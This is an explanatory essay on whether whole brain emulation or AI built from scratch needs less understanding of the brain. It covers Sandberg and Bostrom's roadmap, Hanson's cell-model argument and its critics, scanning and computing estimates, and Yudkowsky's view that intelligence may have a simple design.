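# Brain emulation or AI built from scratch: which route to human-level intelligence needs less understanding of the brain

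## The two routes and what each asks of the researcher

Whole brain emulation and de novo artificial intelligence are two proposed ways to build a machine as capable as a human. De novo AI is software that engineers write or train to do what human minds do, without copying any particular brain. Chess programs and chatbots are examples. In whole brain emulation (emulation, for short), technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a computer model of each of its parts. If the models were good enough, together they would behave as the original brain did. Nobody has yet done this for a human or a mouse.

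Forecasters took up the comparison because the two routes seem to call for different amounts of knowledge, and the one that needs less might arrive first. In 2008 there was a fair case that this would be emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, argued that emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of existing technology might reach, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was. The roadmap still counted AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. *Replication Ethics* (2017) cautions that emulation relies on knowing which features of the brain matter to its function, and that scientists cannot yet tell whether a description in terms of nerve cells and their connections is enough. The dispute is therefore over how much knowledge emulation needs, and of what kind.

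### Neurons, synapses and wiring maps

Neurons are the cells that do most of a brain's signalling. A neuron takes in signals, changes its own state and sends signals on, mostly as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that happen in full or not at all. A synapse is the junction where one neuron influences another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post from 2026. Activity leaves lasting changes in synapses and cells, which neuroscientists call plasticity, and these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

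A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first one in 1986, for the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, after tracing the cells by hand. A connectome of the fruit fly, which has 140,000 neurons, came nearly forty years later, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The largest piece of human brain in the report's survey imaged finely enough to show single synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

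### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Suppose a firm wants to run an old program on a new computer. Its engineers can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer respond exactly as the old one would, and run the old program unchanged. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulation, made this comparison to the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. It appeals to Hanson because whoever writes the emulator does not need to know how the old program works. De novo AI, which he calls "ordinary AI", is like the new program, and an emulated brain, or "em", is like the old program running on new hardware.

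Sandberg and Bostrom give an exact form to the difference between copying a system's results and copying its workings. Let a system have a state $x(t)$ that changes under the influence of inputs $I$, and outputs $O(t)$ that depend on the state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ under a one-to-one matching of the two sets of states. The outputs then agree because the same process produces them, not because someone chose $G$ to make them agree.

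Read strictly, this standard probably rules out emulating any brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the copy and the original can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do only what the original might have done.

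The definition also does not specify how detailed the copy must be. A computer emulator reproduces the processor and the memory but ignores the electric currents in the chips, because the logic of the machine does not depend on their details. This is an example of scale separation, which means that one can predict a system's behaviour at one scale without modelling the finer details. Lasers also have this property, but turbulent fluids do not. Nobody has established whether the brain has it, or at what scale, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible without it.

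Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, and it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The trouble is that a diary holds far too little information to pin down the brain that wrote it. (A diary is a very thin record, of course, and the example leaves open how far a much richer one would narrow the gap.)

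### Two kinds of understanding, and data

"Understanding the brain" can mean two different things. For a small patch of cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, component understanding means knowing which cells it contains, how they connect, and how each responds to the signals that reach it. Functional understanding means knowing why the patch is organised that way, that is, what job it does and how the arrangement gets the job done. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the two are logically separate, and that science could in principle have a complete account of the brain's parts and their interactions without any insight into how these produce intelligence.

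Steven Byrnes works on the why-questions daily. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he wonders, for instance, why certain neurons in the part of a mouse's brain that handles sound have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. Component understanding would cover which cells have the receptor and what happens inside them when oxytocin binds to it. Functional understanding would also cover how this benefits the mouse.

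The 2008 roadmap assumes that emulation needs mostly component understanding: a database of low-level facts about one brain, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Some theories hold that the brain uses synchronised rhythms to bind separate impressions into a single concept. If they are right, a correct model of the cells will produce those rhythms even if its builders never thought about binding. The roadmap accepts that researchers still need some functional understanding to decide which data to collect and to tell whether a model is working. Much of the later disagreement is about how much they need.

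Byrnes contrasts the two routes by imagining their source code. A brain emulation would be an enormous list of neurons, giving each one's properties, its connections to other neurons and the types of synapse involved. AI built from scratch would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with learning algorithms that a person can read and variables with names like "value function". A programmer could write the list from a scan and component understanding, but would need functional understanding to write the readable program.

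Even in the readable program, Byrnes expects a person's memories, beliefs and desires to sit in "giant illegible databases of numbers" that come straight from the scan. A machine can store and use these numbers even if no human understands them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* likens the scan of a brain to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, it estimates that the wiring of a human brain would take about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes, to store. The raw images would take up about a million times more, by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures. Copying a person requires both the scan and rules for what the neurons do with their signals.

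Trained AI shows the same split between knowing a system's parts and understanding what they do. The engineers who build a large network specify every part and have every weight on disk, but they often cannot say what a given group of weights does or why it works. People can therefore build a working machine well before they understand how it functions.

Under this distinction, brain-like AI also counts as de novo AI. It uses the brain's learning algorithms, as neuroscientists work them out, without copying any individual brain. In Byrnes's picture, it is roughly the readable program without the brain scan, and it learns from scratch. It requires far more neuroscience than other de novo AI.

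### What each route demands

In his blog post *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson compares the two routes and describes both as a search for a functional replacement, a substitute that does the same useful job as the original, whatever it is made of. An artificial ear is an example. The routes differ in what they replace, and their other demands on the researcher follow from that.

| | De novo AI | Whole brain emulation |
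|---|---|---|
| **Thing to replace** | Everything useful that a human brain does | The brain cell, in all its types: signals in, change of state, signals out |
| **Knowledge** | Algorithms that can do all those tasks, or a training method that finds them | How each type of cell and synapse responds and changes with use; enough functional understanding to choose and check the data |
| **Data** | Depends on the method: large collections of examples for trained systems, little for hand-written ones | A scan of one brain that shows its wiring and the relevant chemistry; recordings from living cells to fit and test the models |
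| **Computing** | No fixed relation to the brain's own workload | Enough fast parallel hardware to run every cell model at once |
| **Test of success** | Does most economically valuable work at least as well as people | Shows the full range of human behaviour and learning; in the strict version, those of one particular person |

How much a builder must understand about the brain to emulate it depends on the level of detail, because more computing power can make up for less understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which one might model a brain, from whole functional modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Models near the top need little computing power, but the modeller must know what each brain region computes. Further down, the rules get simpler and physicists know them better, but the computing required grows until it may become impossible. Most participants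 in the 2007 workshop expected emulation to require a level between 4, networks of spiking neurons, and 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells.

Even in that middle range, emulation needs large machines. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about a hundred trillion operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top graphics processor of 2025 was fast enough but had well under a third of the memory. For a human, the 2026 forum post gives a figure of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors per emulation, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Its author made these rough estimates with help from the language model Claude, and they are best read as orders of magnitude.

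No comparable calculation exists for AI built from scratch. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, explains why with an example: sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. The person, unlike the computer, does the task with a mind that evolved for other things. Software that does not copy the brain might therefore need far less computing than a brain does, or far more, since the brain proves only that a system with its efficiency can exist.

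The two tests of success also differ somewhat. The table's test for de novo AI follows *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that defines artificial general intelligence by the work a system can do across a wide range of domains. Sandberg and Bostrom set out several levels of success for emulation. At one level, the model shows everything typical of the human species, including a full capacity to learn. At the next, it resembles one individual more than anyone else and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The lower level should be enough for human-level intelligence. A single emulated person would still fail the RAND test, since no one person can do most kinds of work, but a group of copies that had each learned a different occupation could pass. The higher level matters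 to people who want a particular mind. Sandberg thinks emulation makes sense for them, or for anyone who cannot find another way to AI.

### Four positions

Hanson argues that emulation needs less understanding, because what a brain cell does for the brain is easier to model than everything a brain does. According to Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposing view that AI built from scratch needs less, because intelligence may have a much simpler design than the one evolution found. Byrnes argues that emulation won't work until researchers have also reverse-engineered the brain, which would remove most of emulation's supposed advantage. Others expect training to replace much of the understanding needed on both routes. For emulation, a commenter on Byrnes's post calls this distillation, which means fitting a flexible model to a brain's recorded inputs and outputs until it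 reproduces them.

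## The case that emulation needs less, because only brain cells must be modelled

Hanson makes this case in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a short and undated blog post. He wrote it during a burst of excitement about AI, when in his view artificial systems had mastered only a small range of the things people do. That suggests a date before the large language models of the 2020s. The argument has four steps:

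1. On either route, people must understand something well enough to build a functional replacement for it.
2. For de novo AI, that something is the whole brain, or at least almost everything useful that it does. For emulation it is only the brain cell, and only what the cell does for the brain: take in signals, change state, send signals out.
3. Emulation also needs a fine enough scan and enough cheap, fast, parallel computers, but the difficulty of both depends on the cell models. The simpler the cells are to model, the less detail the scan must capture and the smaller the computer can be.
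4. So the relative difficulty of the two routes depends mainly on whether the best models of brain cells are simpler than the best substitutes for brains.

In the second step, the modeller can leave out the work cells do for purposes such as reproducing and defending themselves. Hanson attributes most of cells' vast complexity to such work.

A brain is made of cells, so how could it be simpler than one of them? It couldn't, and Hanson says so. But the last step compares substitutes, and a substitute can be much simpler than the thing it replaces. Write $B$ and $C$ for the complexity of a real brain and a real brain cell, and $b$ and $c$ for the complexity of the simplest working substitutes that people can find for them. A brain contains its cells, so $C \le B$. Nobody would choose a substitute more complex than the original, so $c \le C$. If AI wins the comparison anyway, then

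$$b < c \le C \le B$$

This would mean that someone has found a design for a whole mind that is simpler than the best model of a single brain cell. Hanson thinks this requires the brain to be far more complex than its best substitute, but its cells to be hard to simplify even with clever modelling. He finds this combination odd because, over evolutionary time, many animals must have had slightly simpler brains or brain cells, which needed fewer resources. If the cells are still complex because every simplification reduced intelligence too much, it would be surprising for engineers to find a far simpler design soon.

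It would not be absurd, though. One reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson published the post, gave the example of the pocket calculator, which probably does arithmetic by much simpler methods than a brain uses. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about whether much simpler methods than the brain's could also produce general intelligence.

The comparison is also slightly imprecise, because $c$ has to cover models of many types of brain cell and Hanson does not say how many models that requires. But he can leave out the trillions of connections in an emulated brain. They make the finished program enormous, but a scanner records them, so nobody has to work them out.

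### Why Hanson bets on the cells

Hanson's direct evidence about cells comes from the parts that first process sight and sound. Engineers have built working substitutes for some of these parts, and what the cells there do for the brain looks fairly simple. He adds that most cells in most organs do something simple for the body, and he expects the same of brain cells.

Neither the first stages of hearing nor other organs are very representative of the brain. Engineers may have been able to replace the first stages of hearing because their job was unusually straightforward. In an organ such as muscle, neighbouring cells contract together, so a modeller can average over thousands of them. But each neuron differs from its neighbours in its connections and in how past activity has changed it, and averaging would erase the differences that make one brain unlike another.

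His remaining reasons concern whole brains. He argues that people do a very wide range of tasks, and that doing them all may take a complex system even if a simple one can do each. He also thinks that language, friendship, law and most other distinctive features of human minds and societies are useful, so an advanced society of machines would need something like them. The point about range is weaker now, because language models do many more kinds of task than any system Hanson had in view, though this doesn't show how much their makers had to understand.

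Hanson also argues that even if large chunks of the brain are simple, the rest can be vastly complex. He repeated this on a mailing list in March 2016, adding that people might take a long time to find substitutes for the complex parts even if those parts were small. Rafal Smigrodzki (2016), in the message *sciam blog article*, agreed that some parts are complex but replied that these are the lower parts, which genes wire in detail and which handle tasks such as moving the gut. He thinks that what people call intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, and that the cortex runs a fairly uniform algorithm. On this view, an AI builder can skip the complex parts.

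Smigrodzki, who had spent a few years failing to find the genes that wire one part of the brain, said that altering a mouse and reading out the effects takes six months to a couple of years, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. He put the overall gap in time and cost at about four orders of magnitude. This gap affects how soon researchers will have the knowledge they need, not which route needs less of it. Emulation may need fewer facts than AI does, but researchers must get many of them from living tissue.

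Another of Hanson's readers had spent a few semesters in a lab that simulated biological neural networks, where people found it simpler to model a network of crude neurons than one neuron in full chemical detail. This doesn't count against Hanson's argument, because the crude network could not have replaced any part of a brain. Hanson needs the simplest cell model that still works when billions of copies run together. Experiments on real neurons give some evidence of how simple that model can be.

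### What a simple cell model leaves to be done

Hanson is right in his third step that a more complex cell model needs a finer scan and a bigger computer. But even a simple model could still need a very fine scan and a very big computer.

Take one of the simplest cell models in use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Suppose it turned out to be good enough for every neuron in the brain. The builders would still have to find out which of 86 billion neurons connect to which. The thinnest fibres, Sandberg and Bostrom note, can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the consensus at the 2007 workshop was that a scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The number of blocks in a cubic millimetre is then

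$$\frac{10^6}{5} \times \frac{10^6}{5} \times \frac{10^6}{50} = 8 \times 10^{14}$$

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which a scanner would divide into about $10^{21}$ blocks. A simpler cell model might let the scanner record less chemistry, but it would not reduce the number of blocks, because their size depends on the thickness of the wiring.

Recent progress in scanning fits this view. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, paying people to check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole job might take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. The reasons are a polymer that swells tissue to twenty times its size, so that light microscopes can replace electron microscopes,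 protein labels that make each neuron glow in its own colour, and better tracing software. If he is right, the cost has fallen at least seventyfold without anyone simplifying a cell model.

Computing follows Hanson's rule more closely. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000. The processors would spend most of their time moving data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers had to guess the wiring from a medical scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

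The run shows that large computers can simulate as many very simple cells as a human brain has, but it gives little evidence about whether such cells are good enough. As noted in a 2009 critique in The New Atlantis, researchers can always simplify their neurons further and use the computing power saved to simulate more of them, until they can call a "cat-scale" simulation "human-scale".

Hanson's list of requirements also leaves out the work of setting a cell model's adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. Schons counts at least hundreds of these numbers for a single digital neuron with a few synapses. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has, yet there is still no good computer model of the worm. He concludes that the main obstacle is getting the data to set these numbers, and that storing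 and running the models is a lesser one.

The best data would be recordings of every neuron in a living brain. Sampling each human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second. Today's optical methods can sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second, nearly a million times fewer. Recordings from a sample of cells would be enough if neurons of one type share most of their settings, or if a scan shows enough chemistry to infer those settings. But researchers would then have to learn how to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, which requires more understanding of the components than Hanson's "take in signals, change state, send signals out" suggests.

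So the third step is only partly true. Most of what it leaves out is labour and equipment. The need for these is a strong reason to doubt that emulation is the easier route, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it requires less understanding of the brain.

### The ladder of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Hanson took part in the 2007 workshop, and the resulting roadmap contains a more cautious version of his argument. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as a hypothesis that a database and local rules are enough, and they list the assumptions it depends on. The one closest to Hanson's first two steps, which they call non-organicism, is that emulation requires understanding the parts and how they interact, but not a total understanding of the brain.

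Three of the roadmap's other assumptions depend on the level of detail. Scale separation is the assumption that details stop mattering below some level. Component tractability is the assumption that people can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately. Simulation tractability is the assumption that people could build a computer able to simulate all of those parts. The roadmap arranges the candidate levels in a ladder, adapted from one that neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 down, each level adds to the one above it.

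| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| **1. Computational module** | High-level information and how the mind processes it |
| **2. Brain region connectivity** | Whole brain areas, each with a function, and the links between them |
| **3. Analog network population** | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| **4. Spiking neural network** | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
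| **5. Electrophysiology** | Voltages, currents and ion channels in the parts of each cell |
| **6. Metabolome** | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| **7. Proteome** | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| **8. States of protein complexes** | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| **9. Distribution of complexes** | Where in the cell those structures are |
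| **10. Single molecules** | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| **11. Quantum** | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Sandberg and Bostrom label level 1, the top of the ladder, "Classic AI", which is very like AI built from scratch. Hanson's question then becomes whether the rules at some lower level are easier to find than the program at level 1. Models higher up the ladder need less computing but more understanding. A model near the bottom needs huge amounts of simple information, such as the type and position of every molecule, while one near the top needs a small amount of very complex information.

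A more detailed model omits less, so scale separation is more likely to hold, but it also takes more computing power to run, so simulation tractability is less likely to hold. Detailed models also have more free parameters to set. Emulation is possible only if some level of detail satisfies all three assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels below which the finer detail might not matter. For example, a simple rule for signals and strengths might replace the chemistry of the synapse, or a model might track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and represent only small columns of cortex.

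Their poll of the workshop was informal, and some participants differed from the consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about higher levels. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include parts of levels 8 or 9, though mature ones could mostly run at 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical messengers contribute would probably take level 6 or lower.

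Early emulations might need more detail than later ones, because the first builders will not know which details they can leave out. As a reader of Overcoming Bias put it, "How much you can discard depends on how much you understand." Hanson's shortcut therefore requires builders to keep extra detail, and scanners and computers limit how much they can keep.

Extra detail also cannot entirely replace functional understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation "cannot be achieved" without some. They expect builders to gain a broad understanding of many low-level processes, but one that falls far short of a full account of the mind. They expect this understanding to come gradually, as people build limited emulations, see where they fail and collect better data. In 2008 there were few successes. Most models were far simpler than the systems they described, except for those of a few small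 networks, such as the neurons that drive a lobster's stomach.

### Signals and everything else in the cell

Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation. Hanson gave a reason to expect it in his 2011 Overcoming Bias post *Signal Mappers Decouple*. A signal processor is any device that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. Its physical state, including its temperature and the positions of its atoms, can vary in vastly more ways than its signals do. If all this variation affected the signals, the device would work badly. Good signal processors therefore keep their signals largely independent of their other physical properties, which Hanson calls decoupling. He makes an exception for devices that use random noise on purpose.

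If brains have this property, a modeller can ignore most of their physics. The modeller needs to find only the few quantities that carry signals in each part of the brain, and the rule by which that part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson expects brains to have the property because, over millions of years, natural selection has favoured animals whose brains process signals well. No similar process has shaped the weather, so he sees no reason to expect that a weather model could omit as much and still work.

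Hanson's main evidence was the cochlear implant, which some 200,000 people had at the time. An implant picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the hearing nerve with electrodes, so its designers don't have to simulate the fluid and tissue of a natural ear. It doesn't reproduce the ear's output exactly, but it comes close enough for most practical purposes. Hanson also pointed out that brains keep working after a knock on the head, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most of what most jobs require, even when the drugs interfere with the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. By his standard, an emulation that works about as well as a person on mild drugs would be good enough to take over most work.

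The drug example suggests that the brain tolerates some error even in the quantities a modeller would keep, because these chemicals disturb the signals themselves. But the evidence is one-sided, since anaesthetics are also odd chemicals and they shut down most of what a person does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. A drug also wears off, whereas a small error in a cell model would affect every cell of that type for as long as the emulation ran, including while it learned.

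The economist Bryan Caplan accused Hanson of starting from the metaphor that the mind is a computer and drawing the literal conclusion that it can be uploaded. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he means the comparison literally, since the standard theory is that minds mainly function to process signals. A reader then tried to state Caplan's worry more carefully. Natural selection may make brains better at processing signals, but it can only modify what is already there, and brains have other functions too. So the brain may not be purely a signal processor, and some of its other features may be essential to how it works.

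### Designed machines and evolved brains

Hanson wrote *Signal Mappers Decouple* to answer the writer Timothy Lee, who argued that people can emulate computers only because people design them. A computer's designers specify which details of its operation matter, so whoever writes an emulator can ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected small errors in those guesses to grow, as they do in a long-range weather forecast.

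In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee then objected that Hanson had changed his position. By Lee's account, Hanson had claimed in an earlier interview that one could scan a brain and port it to a computer without understanding how it works, but was now asking researchers to identify its key signals first. Lee also thought the artificial ear was a bad example, because engineers had known for over a century how to turn sound into electrical signals and built the implant from that knowledge, not by scanning and copying a natural ear.

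Lee is right that an ear implant shows the signals leaving an ear depend on only a little of its physics. But the implant's designers knew what an ear is for and built a different device to do the same job. That is the approach of AI built from scratch, applied to one organ. The implant is not evidence that people can copy a system whose function they don't understand.

Hanson replied that he needs only "decent models of each cell type as a signal processor". He said that good models already existed for some cell types and that researchers just had to do the same for the others. This position is consistent. In his view, researchers must know what each cell type contributes to signalling, but not what any circuit does with the result.

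Lee's other example was protein folding. Biologists know the sequence of a protein's building blocks and much of the relevant chemistry, but he wrote that computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein in his readers' lifetimes. He concluded that simulating the brain might never be possible, even with complete knowledge of its parts. Hanson answered that a protein is not a signal processor either, so there is no reason to expect decoupling in how it folds.

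The prediction failed within about a decade, when DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately. Part of Lee's point survives, because AlphaFold learned from known structures instead of simulating how a protein folds, so knowing the parts did not lead straight to the answer. But protein folding is a poor comparison for brain emulation. Lee relied on folding being "NP-hard", a term for problems whose worst cases quickly become too much for any computer. An emulation applies the same local rules again and again, and the work for each step grows roughly in line with the number of synapses. The Fudan run simulated 86 billion neurons in this way. The amount of detail that each neuron requires might still make emulation infeasible.

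Richard Jones, a physicist who studies polymers and large biological molecules, thinks a brain emulation would need molecular detail. He made the case in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines, and Hanson quotes the core of it in the Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Jones on Ems*. Engineers deliberately separate a computer chip's digital signals from the physics underneath, but Jones sees no reason for a brain to have such a separation. The brain's activity constantly remodels its connections and synapses by changing the shapes of large molecules inside them. He concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in biology, and that a wiring map falls far short of recording a brain's state. He adds that molecular processes are random.

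Hanson has an answer to each point:

- Evolved bodies do follow design principles. They have organs, and cells have modules with distinct functions.
- Some chips can also rewire themselves while they run. They are known as field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs.
- Molecules do the work in bones, muscles and lungs too, and engineers can model these organs without tracking them.
- A computer can easily imitate randomness, and most people who think emulation possible expect the scan to record a good deal of chemistry anyway.

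The point about randomness seems right, but the comparison with other organs is weaker. An artificial heart can pump blood without copying anything from the heart it replaces, but an emulation has to copy what the brain has learned. If synapses store this in the states of their molecules, the scan must capture those states, or something simpler that reliably correlates with them. The comparison with the reconfigurable chip doesn't settle what the scan must capture either. The chip's engineers gave each switch a short list of possible settings, and Hanson's reply doesn't establish that a synapse has a similarly short list.

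A reader of the same exchange described an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on this kind of chip, an FPGA. He tried many random configurations, kept the ones that were best at telling two tones apart, varied them and repeated the process. By the reader's account on Overcoming Bias, the resulting circuit had no digital layer and depended on fine analogue details of the chip, including stray electrical effects that a designer would try to suppress. A copy based only on its wiring diagram, with each part modelled as an ideal switch, would not have worked.

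Thompson's circuit is a counterexample to the idea that anything that processes signals must decouple them from its physics. Selection for a good output can produce a circuit that exploits whatever physical effects are available. But brains probably have to work under more varied conditions than the circuit, which only had to work on the chip on which it evolved. Genes have to build a working brain in every generation, from cells that are never quite alike, and the brain has to keep working through fevers, injuries and ageing. Genes that relied on a delicate stray effect would often fail. This supports Hanson's view, but only for effects that vary from one brain to the next. Selection could still have used molecular details that all neurons reliably share, and a modeller would have to find the ones it used.

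### A processor copied from photographs

The Visual6502 project did something close to what Hanson proposes, though on a chip whose workings people already knew. The 6502 is a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, and versions of it ran early home computers and games consoles. Members of the project photographed the bare chip, traced its wiring from the pictures, and simulated it in software, treating each transistor as a simple switch. The simulation could run the original programs. To build it, they did not have to work out from the photographs which region did arithmetic, or why the chip's designers had laid it out that way.

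The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then used the simulated chip to test the methods of their own field. Their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), treats three old video games as the chip's behaviours. They had a perfect wiring map and a complete record of every transistor, which no one studying a brain has. They disabled transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and looked for rhythms in the activity and for transistors that responded to the brightness of the screen. These methods found many patterns but explained very little. For example, some transistors were essential to only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed still did a basic, general job that the game happened to depend on, so it would be wrong to call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

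For this machine, component understanding was enough to make a working copy, but even perfect data did not give the researchers functional understanding. The same point had appeared, in principle, in a critique in The New Atlantis eight years earlier. Someone who can follow every instruction in a processor can predict exactly what a program will do and still not understand how it is organised. An accurate model of a brain could likewise be as hard to understand as the brain.

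Jonas and Kording's result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach AI by reverse-engineering the brain with today's methods. It doesn't show that de novo AI is the harder route, because it doesn't affect attempts to build AI without studying the brain. Similarly, a programmer can write a game like Donkey Kong for a modern computer without ever looking inside a 6502 chip.

The comparison between the 6502 chip and the brain fails first because people already understood the chip's transistors. According to The New Atlantis, anyone who wants to emulate a mind must know its basic functional unit and which of that unit's physical properties are irrelevant. The Visual6502 team could look up both for the chip before photographing it, because engineers had designed the transistors to act as switches. Lee's objection holds here, since the project shows that copying works once people have a good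 model of the parts, as they did for the 6502.

The chip's wiring also stays the same while it runs, and its programs come from outside, so a photograph of the chip doesn't have to include them. A brain's skills and memories are stored in its tissue, and its wiring changes with use, so a scan must record the tissue's present state and enough about each synapse to predict how it will change. Checking an emulated brain would also be harder. Running the old software on a copied chip tends to reveal wiring mistakes quickly, but an emulated brain with a slightly wrong rule for plasticity might behave normally for an hour and lose its memories over the following month.

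## The case that de novo AI needs less, because intelligence may have a simpler design

An AI built from scratch doesn't have to match an existing brain, so if it thinks well, it doesn't matter whether any part of it resembles a neuron. People who favour this route suspect that the brain is just one complicated way to produce intelligence, and that it is made of cells only because no other material was available to evolution. If engineers can find a simpler way, they may not need to understand the brain at all.

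Many early AI researchers took for granted that they could build intelligence without understanding the brain. The philosopher John Searle pointed this out in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", which argued that running the right program isn't enough to give a machine a mind. Some defenders of AI replied by imagining a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found this reply strange, because he had thought they saw the mind as a program and the brain as its hardware, so that one could study the mind without studying the brain. If researchers had to know how the brain worked before they could do AI, he remarked, they wouldn't bother with AI. The remark shows that much of AI's appeal lay in skipping neuroscience. It isn't evidence that intelligence has a simpler design, because Searle was describing his opponents' premise, which he rejected.

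### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky defended the idea that intelligence may have a simple design against Hanson, on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Both exchanges, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), were mainly about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later summary of that scenario, which starts when a small team finds one big innovation in the architecture of AI software. Such an innovation is possible only if general intelligence depends heavily on a few ideas. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail.

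Yudkowsky argues this partly on the grounds that evolution is a poor designer, because it can only make small changes to what already exists. He describes the human brain as a layer of icing on a chimpanzee brain that never evolved for general intelligence, and notes that the same process built the retina backward. In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that even neurons may be a bad material that evolution could not replace, because switching to a better one would have required many simultaneous changes. If he is right, evolution would have produced a complicated brain whether or not a simple design for intelligence exists, so the brain's complexity is weak evidence against one.

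He also argues that humans are only just intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, such a civilisation would have appeared earlier. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. To Yudkowsky, this suggests that a better design can achieve things that adding more brains can't. His example of a deep insight is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things depend on which others. A program can use it to update probabilities consistently as evidence comes in, and the same mathematics applies to diagnosing a sick patient or a broken engine.

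Hanson accepts that evolution left room for improvement, but not that the improvements are easy to find. He says a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He also sets aside the speed of transistors, which Yudkowsky puts at more than a million times that of neurons, because every AI team can buy the same chips. Anyone who runs an emulation can buy them too. Hanson thinks people pulled ahead of chimpanzees through culture. Language let them pass on discoveries precisely, and free hands gave them more use for what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, so a large difference in results doesn't require a large difference in brain design.

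Even without the point about culture, the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence that intelligence has a simple design. It suggests that the last step to human intelligence was small, but that step started from a chimpanzee's brain, which Yudkowsky himself considers hugely more sophisticated than the AI he was criticising. An engineer who starts from nothing must also supply whatever the chimpanzee already had.

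### Hanson's label for the view

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky the view that intelligence has an "essential simplicity". This is partly fair, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". He expected a well-designed mind to do more than a person while using less data and computing.

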